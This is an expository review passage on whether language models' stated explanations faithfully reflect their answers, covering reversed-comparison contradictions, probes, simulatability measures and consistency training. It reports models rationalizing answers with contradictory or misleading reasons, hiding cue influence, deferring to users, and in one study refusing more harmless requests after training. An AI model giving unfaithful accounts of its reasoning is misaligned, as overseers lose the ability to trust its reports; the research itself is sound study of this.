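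A model can also apply different standards to the same facts when a comparison is reversed. Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, is at about 24° south, and the Ajay River in India is at about 23° north. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 responses. Many of these responses argued that neither place can meaningfully be "south of" the other because they are on different continents. When asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, the model compared their latitudes and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 responses. The two explanations contradict each other, because the second relies on a north–south order that the first says doesn't exist between continents.

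Sometimes the contradiction is even more direct. When Gemini 1.5 Pro compared two Californian ZIP codes, two responses to one question justified a yes by stating that ZIP codes increase from west to east across the country, while three responses to the reversed question justified the same answer with the opposite rule.

Among models with at least 30 flagged pairs, a median of 52% of flagged pairs involved changed facts without switched arguments, and 18% involved switched arguments without changed facts. Switched arguments appeared in 45% of flagged pairs when pairs that also involved changed facts are included.

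The figures for switched arguments are unreliable. Two of the researchers had labelled 227 pairs by hand before building the automatic classifier, and their labels agreed with only 32% of the switches it reported. It tended to count superficial changes of wording as new arguments, and it missed about 40% of the switches they had marked. It did much better on changed facts, where their labels agreed with 79% of its reports and it missed only 4% of the changes they had marked.

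### Does the wording change what the model recalls?

Arcuschin and colleagues consider a rival explanation for the contradictions. The wording of a question may affect which facts the model recalls, and those facts may then determine the answer. In that case, the reasoning would come before the answer, and each of the model's explanations would accurately describe an unstable process.

One example shows why changed facts are not conclusive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking enabled, compared the release dates of two Indian films, *Taal* and *Puratchikkaaran*. It correctly dated *Taal* to 1999 throughout, but changed the date of *Puratchikkaaran* to fit its answer. It answered yes in all 25 responses when asked whether *Taal* came out later, and in 23 of 25 when asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* did.

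The model does not know that date. When the researchers asked for it directly, either with thinking on or with an answer already begun for the model to complete, it gave years from 1987 to 2014, and eight of its ten guesses fell after 1999. A model guessing this way would be very unlikely to place the film before 1999 in all 25 responses, so the question must have influenced the guess. The model may have leaned towards yes and picked a date to match, or the words "*Taal* released later" may have prompted an early date for the other film. The model expressed uncertainty about the dates in its thinking text in 32% of responses, but never in its final replies.

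As evidence, the group-wide leaning has the same weakness. If the wording "Is X longer?" tends to make a model produce a large number for X, the model will lean towards yes on every question worded that way, without any answer being fixed in advance.

Switched arguments are better evidence against the recall account, because the facts stay the same. The Ajay River responses fit that account poorly. Answer flipping does too, because faulty recall can't explain an error that appears only after correct reasoning. The classifier found flips in 93.7% of the flagged pairs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking, and human readers had found them in 84% of 45 such pairs from the first version. "Rationalization" doesn't describe flips well either, since the model didn't adjust its reasoning to support the answer. Flips look more like a habit of writing one of the two words.

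*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measures such habits by comparing neutral questions, which offer options A and B, with yes/no versions. In English, the yes/no format increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. In all but one model, the increase persisted when the wording made "no" the answer that expressed agreement. But a general preference for "no" can't explain all of the reversed-question results, because the models' leaning depends on the property and the comparison. For example, Claude leaned towards yes about the films, and Gemini towards no about the latitudes.

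A preference for the item named first could also produce contradictory answers without any change in recall. A model that tends to treat the first-named item as the larger one will say yes to "Is X bigger than Y?" and yes again to the reverse. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave ten open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for the lengths. The models' own numbers would have given the right answer more often than their direct choices did. The order of the two names was the strongest of the three shortcuts tested. The smaller Qwen model was about twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model preferred.

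Lehmann and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning moved all the models back towards their own numbers. The models in the reversed-question study all reasoned step by step, so the order of the names probably affected them less.

### Looking for the leaning before the reasoning starts

If a leaning settles the answer in advance, traces of it should be present inside the model before it writes any reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for such traces in Llama 3.3 70B. They grouped the questions into 58 templates, one for each combination of the 29 properties with "greater" or "less", and calculated how often the model said yes to each template. They then trained probes, which are simple models, to predict this frequency from Llama's internal activity while it processed the prompt. They tested 11 positions in the prompt and layers 20 to 80 of the network. Each probe was trained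 on 28 properties and tested on the remaining one, rotating through all 29.

They scored each probe by the fraction of variance it left unexplained, which is its squared error divided by the squared error from always predicting the average. The best probe, at layer 44, scored 33%, so it accounted for about two thirds of the variance between templates before the model had generated a word.

The probe predicts a group's average leaning rather than the answer to a particular question. It worked best on the activity at a colon, and the only colon in the standard prompt comes after the topic ("about US counties:") and before the question. If the probe used that colon, it worked from the topic alone, because the model processes text from left to right and had not yet reached the two names or the direction of the comparison. The result would then show only that some topics go with yes and others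 with no, not that the answer to each question is fixed in advance. The test on unseen properties would also be weaker than it appears, since the latitude and longitude questions about US counties begin with the same words.

The probes also don't show whether the model uses the information they detect. To test this, Arcuschin and colleagues suggest shifting the model's internal activity along the direction a probe has found and checking whether the answers change. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) applies this approach to other questions, such as whether a statement about sport is plausible, in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

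### Temperature, resampling and the choice of judge

Several checks tested whether the flagged pairs were accidents of sampling. Temperature controls how random a model's word choice is. At temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, GPT-4o-mini's rate was 13.1%, 13.7% and 12.7%, and the same templates produced the contradictions each time. Using five of the ten responses per question changed the models' rates by 0.4 percentage points on average. Replacing the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed the rates of the three models tested by at most 0.1 points. Response length had almost no relation to whether a pair was flagged.

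Individual pairs were less stable than the overall rates. For the eight models with the lowest rates, the researchers collected 100 responses to each question in the flagged pairs and applied the conditions again. On average, 76.5% of a model's flagged pairs still qualified. Two models with only a handful of flagged pairs raised this average, because all of their pairs qualified again and every model counted equally. The average for the other six was about 69%, so around three in ten of the flagged pairs among the more consistent models may have been due to chance.

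The cut-offs are also a matter of judgement. Requiring an accuracy gap of 40 points and a leaning of three raises GPT-4o-mini's rate to 18.1%, while requiring 60 and ten lowers it to 9.1%. The ranking of the models stays much the same, so the study supports comparisons between models better than it supports any single percentage.

### Ambiguous questions and the fall in rates

An ambiguous question is harder to rule out than chance as the cause of a contradiction, because it can produce the same contradiction every time. One published example compares the areas of Pavlohrad in Ukraine and Mérida in Venezuela. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the large thinking budget answered that each city was smaller than the other, in eight of ten responses to one version of the question and nine of ten to the other. Its responses cited different boundaries for Mérida, and the English and Spanish editions of Wikipedia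 also give different areas, about 59 and 27 square kilometres. The model still used the smaller boundary more often when this supported a yes, though a clearer question might have produced no contradiction.

The rates fell sharply as the filtering improved. In the 2025 version, they ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%. In the final version, Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from 19.6% to 6.54%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking from 16.3% to 1.84%, DeepSeek R1 from 5.3% to 0.37%, and GPT-4o from 4.9% to 0.37%. Arcuschin and colleagues credit the removal of ambiguous questions. The final version also requires a minimum difference between the compared items, which may have contributed, because the earlier version compared adjacent items in a sorted list and must have included many near-ties.

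One of the researchers read 300 pairs that had passed the filter and still judged 2.0% of them ambiguous. A second reader judged 1.5% of 200 pairs ambiguous. The two agreed on nearly all the clear questions, but on three of the ten that either of them called ambiguous.

An error rate of 2% can't explain GPT-4o-mini's rate of 13.49%, and it is well below the rates for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. However, nine of the fifteen models have rates below 2%, so although not every ambiguous question leads to a contradiction, ambiguous questions could in principle account for all of their flagged pairs.

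A further experiment made terms like "south of" in the geographical questions harder to misread. It used 2,650 new pairs in which places compared by latitude had almost the same longitude, and places compared by longitude had almost the same latitude. GPT-4o-mini still contradicted itself on 9.06% of these pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 4.72%. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 1.02% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking to 0.87%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no flagged pairs. The effect is therefore well established in the weaker models, but in the strongest ones it is close to the limit of what these questions can detect.

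### Models of 2026

All the models in the study are now old, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the reversed-question test on models released in 2026. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) follows up the study by looking for unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. It finds more cases in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but its experiments alter the input in ways other than reversing the question.

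The closest test on a 2026 model concerns logic. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 simple questions and four rewordings of each. One rewording reverses the right answer by adding a negation, as when "Is the ground wet?" becomes "Is the ground not wet?" OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered both of these versions correctly in 98.6% of cases and all five versions correctly in 86.6%. Most of its failures were on stacked negations and conditional statements. The researchers recorded only the answers, so their results don't show whether the model's explanations contradicted each other.

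They also found that extra reasoning can increase refusals, though it reduced them in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 250 questions about "all" and "some", GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" five times without extended reasoning and 119 times with it, and that answer was wrong every time.

Current models still give uneven answers to closely related questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on families of four similar, easy tasks. The best five models were right in 96% to 98% of single attempts, but on average they got every version right in all four attempts for only 85.8% of the families. Most of the errors (73%) involved misreading a picture. The test includes no reversed comparisons or explanations.

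The older results suggest that a rerun on current models would flag few pairs. Gemini's rate fell from 6.54% for 1.5 Pro to 0.14% for 2.5 Pro, which fits the objection that such signals vanish in stronger models. But Claude's rate without thinking rose from 0.45% for 3.5 Sonnet to 1.84% for 3.7 Sonnet. To measure rates as low as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, researchers would need questions that are harder for the model, with far fewer than 2% of them ambiguous.

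## Does a stated reason predict the model's answer to the next case?

A reason usually applies to more cases than the one it explains. In the sparrow example from Chen, Singh and colleagues, a reader who takes the model's explanation that "all birds can fly" at face value expects the model to say that penguins can fly too. The model says they can't, and the reader can see that this answer contradicts the earlier explanation without needing a second one.

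Simulatability is how well an observer who has read an explanation can predict the model's answers to related inputs. Testing it avoids some of the difficulties of finding contradictory explanations, because a yes or no is easier to check than a sentence of free text. It also scores ordinary explanations instead of only listing failures. However, it is hard to decide what an explanation implies. Taken literally, "all birds can fly" covers penguins, but people often say such things while allowing for exceptions. The model's answer that penguins can't fly is also correct, so the mistake is the overly broad reason.

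### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, developed this idea into a test for free-text explanations. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it isn't.

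The test compares the model's answers with those an observer infers. Let e be the explanation of the original answer and x′ a related question. The observer's inference h(x′) is either an answer or "cannot tell". Let C be the set of related questions for which e implies an answer, and M(x′) the model's actual answer. Then

precision = the share of questions x′ in C for which h(x′) = M(x′),

generality = 1 − the average similarity between two questions in C.

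Precision measures whether the answers an explanation implies are right, and generality measures the variety of questions it covers. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it implies answers to a wider range of questions.

Annotators had to judge whether an explanation implied an answer, using ordinary background knowledge when needed. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can use chopsticks, because pigs are omnivores, while "Omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about chopsticks. Annotators sometimes disagreed, for example on whether an explanation comparing the lifespans of monkeys and humans implied an answer about turtles and sharks. The model's background knowledge may also differ from the annotator's. A model that doesn't class pigs as omnivores could deny that pigs can use chopsticks without contradicting itself, but the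 test would count this as a failure.

The researchers used language models to write the related questions. StrategyQA is a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and about 59% of the related questions for it had an implied answer. Precision on StrategyQA was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. These scores are modest, since random guessing would give 50%. On a second task, choosing which of two replies people preferred, the researchers used GPT-4 in place of the human observer, and precision ranged from 85% to 93%. Whether the models wrote their explanations before or after their answers made no clear difference.

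The researchers tested whether precision can detect bad explanations by making models justify the answer they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. This was an easy test because each forced explanation supported an answer the model had rejected. An unfaithful explanation of the answer the model did give would be harder to detect.

Human ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision (0.012), while the raters' correlation with one another was 0.388. This agrees with Jang and colleagues' finding that well-rated explanations can still contradict each other. Chen, Zhong and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people like may not make the explanations more predictive.

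The study did not measure how well observers predict the model's answers without the explanation, so precision can't show how much the explanation contributed. A reader who knew only that GPT-4 had said yes about the BLT might also have guessed yes for pork belly.

### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues fill this gap by measuring the predictions twice. A reference model answers a question about one case and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the case, the answer and a related case, and predicts the reference model's answer to the related case. It then makes another prediction with the explanation added. Normalized simulatability gain, or NSG, compares the two accuracies:

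NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Suppose predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it. The gain is 0.09 and the largest possible gain is 0.30, so NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, meaning the explanations removed 30% of the errors. If the predictors had started at 85%, the same nine-point gain would have removed 60% of the errors. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction with the explanations, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative value means they made the predictions worse.

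The study covers 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The questions include whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave soon, whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and whom a self-driving car should spare. In six of the datasets, both cases in a pair are real records that differ in at most two features. The moral dilemmas have no fixed list of features, so the researchers paired them by a different rule.

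Using real records avoids absurd cases. When the researchers tried an earlier method that changes one feature at a time, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. Keeping the cases similar also makes the observer's predictions depend less on background knowledge. Mayne and colleagues criticise an item from the 2023 study in which a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea. The observer must then predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, which requires knowing the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

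Overall, all 18 models' explanations helped the predictors. NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5.2, average accuracy across five predictors rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 34.7%. Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size. NSG varied much more by subject, averaging 42.8% across all models on the diabetes questions but 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%.

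Even with the explanations, the predictors were wrong about GPT-5.2 on 18% of pairs. Some errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently each time. To estimate how much this limits prediction, the researchers collected repeated answers from two models. Always predicting the most frequent answer would have given an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, but the measured values were about 35% for both. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

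The explanations that models write for users predicted their next answers better than their chains of thought did. The researchers could compare the two only for the Qwen models, whose chains of thought averaged 722 words and whose explanations averaged 135. The longer text may contain the relevant reasons but make them harder to find. The researchers also prompted the models to state the most important factors in their explanations, but gave no comparable instruction for the chains of thought.

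The score also depends on which model makes the predictions. The explanations raised the accuracy of three open models by 11 to 12 percentage points, and that of GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which were more accurate, by about 5. By the formula, the explanations removed about a third of the open models' errors and slightly less than a quarter of the other two's. Without an explanation, all the predictors expected the answer to change too often. The open models predicted a change in 30% to 39% of the pairs where the answer stayed the same, and explanations roughly halved this error rate. A text that only argued firmly for the original answer might have had some of the same effect.

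Other researchers have used the two-stage design. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added a stage without explanations to the 2023 test. Mayne and colleagues describe Hong and Roth's results as positive. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the design to compare models' own explanations with verbal summaries of which parts of the input mattered. This paper keeps the context fixed and changes the question, as Camburu and colleagues did with the picture of the dog.

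### Comparison with other models' explanations

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help as much by replacing each model's explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the average NSG for the top three models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (percentage points) |
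|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations led to better predictions in every family, and the differences are statistically significant. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time at the company, while Claude stressed that her pay was low and her post junior for her age and education. In the related case, she had a longer tenure and a higher degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer to the related case when they read its own explanation, but were wrong when they read the other model's.

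Mayne and colleagues take the differences as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decision-making, meaning knowledge that an outside observer lacks. But other models' explanations supplied between 88% and 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit comes from information that any capable model could give about why someone might reach that answer.

The remaining few points can also be explained without privileged access. A model that made up its explanation after answering would still draw on the same learned associations for both. If it had learned to associate short tenure with leaving, that association would influence both its explanation and its next prediction, even if the model had no access to its own reasoning.

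*Would this change your answer?* used a different test and found no privileged access. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each learned to make predictions about itself and, in a separate run, about the other model from the same data. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The researchers suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or may appear only after more training. Since the test scored yes/no predictions instead of free explanations, it doesn't directly refute the result in the table.

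### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Explanations improved predictions on average, but all five predictors were wrong after reading some of them. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and between 5.8% and 8.8% for the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models they list. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right beforehand, so the count includes some cases they would have got wrong anyway.

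In one of the moral dilemmas, a self-driving car has lost its brakes. If it continues ahead, it will hit a barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerves, it will kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping the current course "is generally preferred over swerving". The related case swaps the genders, so continuing would kill four women and swerving would kill four men. By that principle the car should still continue, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices after citing a similar principle.

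Each model's choice spares the women in both versions, so gender could be the cause, although neither explanation mentions it. However, each model answered each version only once, and the choices may have been partly random. In another dilemma, with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2 said it was choosing "arbitrarily". A model that picks at random will sometimes appear to abandon a principle, and only repeated answers to both versions could distinguish random choice from an effect of gender.

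Allowing two features to differ makes some failures hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white executive who had never married earned more than $50,000, and called her occupation the dominant factor. It predicted a lower income for a woman with the same job and education who was Black and divorced. The explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, so it clearly left out something that affected the prediction, but the pair can't show whether this was race, marital status or the combination.

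The wider pattern doesn't support concealed prejudice as the main cause of such cases, even though they look like it. On the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age changed. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models mostly have trouble putting complicated judgements about relevant features into words.

### Do error-based tests lose their signal?

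Mayne and colleagues argue that tests based on finding errors become uninformative as models improve. They mean tests that plant a misleading hint in the prompt and tests that look for faulty reasoning, including the reversed questions of Arcuschin and colleagues. A model that knows the areas of two cities will answer a comparison and its reverse correctly, so it will pass even if its explanations are unfaithful. The researchers quote Anthropic's model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness.

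A simulatability test works even if the model makes no mistakes. A good diagnostic model should give different answers for different patients, and the test measures whether its explanations help someone predict those differences.

The objection applies best to questions with a right answer that the model can learn. Better knowledge won't settle a choice between killing four men and killing four women, and even the best models in the study correctly predicted the recorded outcomes of the other cases only about two thirds of the time. GPT-5.2, among the strongest models available at the time, still contradicted its own stated reason when it dropped its principle of inaction. Researchers who want to find contradictions in strong models can choose questions of this kind.

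Searching for contradictions also produces specific cases to examine. A hospital couldn't tell from an NSG of 35% which explanations to distrust, and Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average can't provide the guarantees that safety-critical uses need. Their measure may also become less informative as predictors improve, since explanations already helped the stronger predictors less. If a predictor could work out every answer from the case alone, explanations couldn't improve its predictions, and NSG would be undefined.

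What the objection does rule out is treating a low contradiction rate as proof of faithful explanations. The model may simply know the answers.

### Training for consistency

Ordinary training may already make explanations more predictive. Mayne and colleagues tested Olmo 3, an open model family with released versions from each stage of training. NSG was flat or fell while the models learned to predict text. It rose during most of their later training as assistants, reaching 34.3% for the final version of the larger model. Several research groups have also trained models specifically for consistency.

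In explanation-consistency finetuning, a method by Chen, Singh and colleagues, GPT-4 reads a question and its explanation, then writes follow-up questions that the explanation can answer. Claude 2 answers them consistently with the explanation, and the tested model, Llama 2 13B, trains on the results. If the explanation says that sparrows can fly because all birds can fly, the consistent answer to a question about penguins is that they can fly too. This is false, so the training data can include answers that are consistent but untrue.

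Precision on the four training datasets rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, a relative gain of 10.0%, and accuracy rose slightly. But when Llama 2 wrote its own training data for StrategyQA, consistency improved by 4.4% while accuracy fell by 5.4%.

Two of the examples show different ways in which explanations became a better guide to the model's answers. In one, Llama 2 first explained that television shows are typically cancelled after three seasons, but none of its answers to the follow-up questions fitted this. After training, it gave a less sweeping explanation. In the other, it gave the release years of two superhero films to show which came first. Training left this explanation unchanged, but its consistency score rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because the model's answers to the follow-up questions changed to fit the explanation.

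Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a model for reasoning that lets another model, the simulator, predict its answer to a second question. In one version, the first question contains a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and the second is the same question without the cue. If the model follows the cue but its reasoning omits this, the simulator will probably predict the same answer to both questions and be wrong. The model then rewrites its reasoning to include the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to make the simulator's prediction correct. Training makes successful versions more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely.

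The score for this version is the geometric mean of two rates, how often the simulator detects a cue that changed the answer and how often it correctly rules out one that didn't. The score rose by about 35 points. On natural language inference, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b revealed the cue's influence in 12% of the relevant cases before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%.

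One test item asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut after he had said he was saving it, and the user suggests that it wasn't. Before training, the model mentioned the user's opinion in its reasoning and agreed with it, but didn't acknowledge that the opinion had influenced its answer. After training, the model still deferred to the user but did so openly, writing that people would typically judge the act unacceptable but that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective".

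The other version uses more general variations, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking the same question about something else. On these, simulator accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The gap between 35 and 2 somewhat overstates the difference, because the two scores use different scales and the researchers chose variations on which the simulator and the tested model disagreed about the right answer. On two of the four main datasets, even this small gain came from the answers becoming more predictable rather than from better reasoning.

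The training didn't transfer between the two versions. It also barely worked for cues against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one. Hase and Potts suspect the model has trouble with negation. Whatever the cause, a model that had learned to report everything that influences its answers should have improved on both.

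Training on more varied examples seems to transfer further. *Would this change your answer?* used an AI agent to find odd behaviour in replies to real users' prompts and test possible causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Two Qwen models were trained on thousands of such experiments to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour. They also became better at judging the influence of planted cues, which the training had not targeted.

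Training the same models to write open-ended explanations was less successful. The new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific and often wrong claims about what would change the behaviour.

The two ways to seek consistency, changing the explanation and changing the behaviour, can also be trained separately. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to state how it handles a type of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination, and compared the stated rule with its actual responses. Training the rules to fit the responses raised NSG from −0.09 to 0.81. These rules cover whole categories of requests and predict only whether the model will refuse, so the figure isn't comparable with those of Mayne and colleagues. Training the responses to fit the rules reduced the success rate of harmful requests on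 a safety test from 15% to 0.5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%, and the rules still predicted refusals poorly, with an NSG of −0.29.

### What a pass is worth after training

The more often inaccurate explanations fail a consistency test, the stronger the evidence that an explanation that passes is accurate. If, hypothetically, accurate explanations pass 95% of the time and inaccurate ones 60%, a pass multiplies the odds that the explanation is accurate by 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6. If training teaches the model to make inaccurate explanations pass 90% of the time, the factor falls to about 1.06, and a pass is almost no evidence of accuracy.

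If training has made a model's behaviour follow its explanations, as with the superhero films, the explanations do predict its answers. This helps a reader who only needs to know what the model will do next, but it helps less with understanding what produced the answer, because a model can learn to predict behaviour without any access to the process behind it. Llama had no access to Qwen's internal reasoning, yet it learned to predict Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did.

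Training can also produce explanations too vague for any answer to contradict. In early experiments by Pres and colleagues, models often ended up reporting that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. This may be true in some sense, but a reader can't tell from it which requests the model will refuse. To prevent such vagueness, the researchers required the model to state what it would and wouldn't generate, and under what conditions. They also had several AI judges with different ethical outlooks score each response against the rule, since judges are more likely to disagree about a vague one.

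The tests differ in how well they detect vagueness. A vague explanation such as "be safe" passes a search for contradictions because there is nothing in it to contradict. Precision counts only the questions for which an explanation implies an answer, so a model can raise its score by giving explanations that imply fewer answers. NSG detects vagueness better because an explanation that doesn't help the predictor produces no gain. A trained model's contradiction rate therefore means little unless we also measure how many answers its explanations imply.

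A pass is stronger evidence when the case is of a kind that the training left out. Hase and Potts kept six cues out of training, and their model improved on those too. All six favoured an answer, however, and the researchers found the limits of the training only when they tried cues against an answer. Without that test, the improvement might have suggested a general habit of reporting influences.

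## How is a real contradiction told apart from noise or a badly built pair?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can contradict itself even when it receives the same question twice. A contradiction across two near-identical inputs therefore means little until researchers know how often the model contradicts itself when each input is repeated. The pair may also be faulty, or the person or program comparing the explanations may mistakenly flag a conflict.

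### Subtracting the contradictions that chance produces

Suppose a model has only two reasons to choose from, A and an opposing reason B. It gives A with probability p on one input and q on the other, and B the rest of the time. If it answers each input once, the two reasons contradict each other at the rate

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq.

Two responses to the first input contradict each other at the rate 2p(1 − p), and two responses to the second at the rate 2q(1 − q). The average of these is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting it from the rate across the pair leaves an excess of

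(p + q − 2pq) − (p + q − p² − q²) = (p − q)².

| p | q | Contradictions across the pair | Average on one input alone | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 46% | 45% | 1 point |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 81 points |

In the first case, the model contradicts itself 46% of the time, but it would do so almost as often on repeated runs of the same input. In the second case, the model nearly always gives A for one input and B for the other, so chance explains little of the 90.5% contradiction rate.

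Estimating the excess takes many responses. If p and q are both 0.5 and researchers collect ten responses to each input, the squared difference between the two observed shares will average 0.05, a false excess of five percentage points. This error arises because the calculation in effect compares each response with itself as well as with the others. Leaving out the self-comparisons removes it.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) apply the same subtraction to language models that grade other models' output. They gave 880 items to 25 grading models, using two wordings of the instructions and repeating each wording once. When the task was to rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, Llama 3 8B always gave the same rating when the wording was repeated, but did so for 66.8% of items when the wording changed. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same rating for 67.0% of items when the wording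 was repeated and 61.6% when it changed. Rewording therefore lowered agreement by 33 points for Llama and by about 5 for DeepSeek, and the smaller drop could be chance. Comparing only the two wordings would have made the models look about equally unsteady.

Noise can also hide a real effect. If coin tosses replaced half of the responses in the second row of the table, p and q would become 0.725 and 0.275, and the excess would fall from 81 points to 20. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret a result if the model's responses to repeats of the same input match less than 90% of the time. In a pilot study, a wrong setting lowered that figure to 86.4%, which was enough to make the effect disappear.

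Turning off random sampling doesn't rule out contradictions caused by tiny differences in probability, because the model then always picks the most likely next word. If one word decides whether it gives reason A or reason B, and A has a probability of 51% on one input and 49% on the other, the model will contradict itself every time.

When there are more than two possible answers, researchers can compare the full distributions of responses. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, collected 30 responses to each original question and 30 to versions that began with an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. The less the two sets of responses differed, the more likely the answer was to be correct. On arithmetic problems, this measure separated right from wrong answers better than agreement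 among repeated responses did, scoring 0.917 against 0.861 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A model can thus give the same answer reliably in one context and still give a different one in another. However, the method pools all the altered versions, so the effects of two sentences that shift the answer in opposite directions may cancel out.

### Would any other edit have done the same?

When a paraphrase produces contradictory explanations more often than chance would, that is already evidence of unstable reasoning, because the reasons should not have changed. When researchers change one feature of a case, such as a patient's gender, they also need to know whether that feature caused the contradiction or whether any edit of that size would have.

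In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and kept the gender the same, the model changed its answer in 14.1%. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% rate is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

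They then re-examined a published study in which two Llama models made triage decisions after edits to the patient's gender or the writing style. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than random sampling would produce, but only two of those also exceeded the effect of a paraphrase. The paraphrase has to alter about as many words as the edit under test, because larger rewordings have larger effects. On one triage question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrases grew from 5% to 60% of the text.

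Some effects remain after the comparison with paraphrasing. The smaller Llama model changed its answer to "Is this patient male?" 87% of the time after a gender swap, far more often than after a paraphrase. Counting changed answers can also miss a consistent shift in one direction. When Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether a biography described a professor or a nurse, swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but making the person female consistently shifted the model's internal scores away from "professor".

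By this standard, a loan applicant's religion is a credible cause of the decisions if changing it shifts them in one direction across many applications, and by more than a harmless rewording does. A failed comparison doesn't prove that the feature has no influence. The sample may be too small to show an effect (the triage study had only 100 cases), or a paraphrase may accidentally change the meaning, which can shift decisions and make the baseline too large.

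### Badly built pairs

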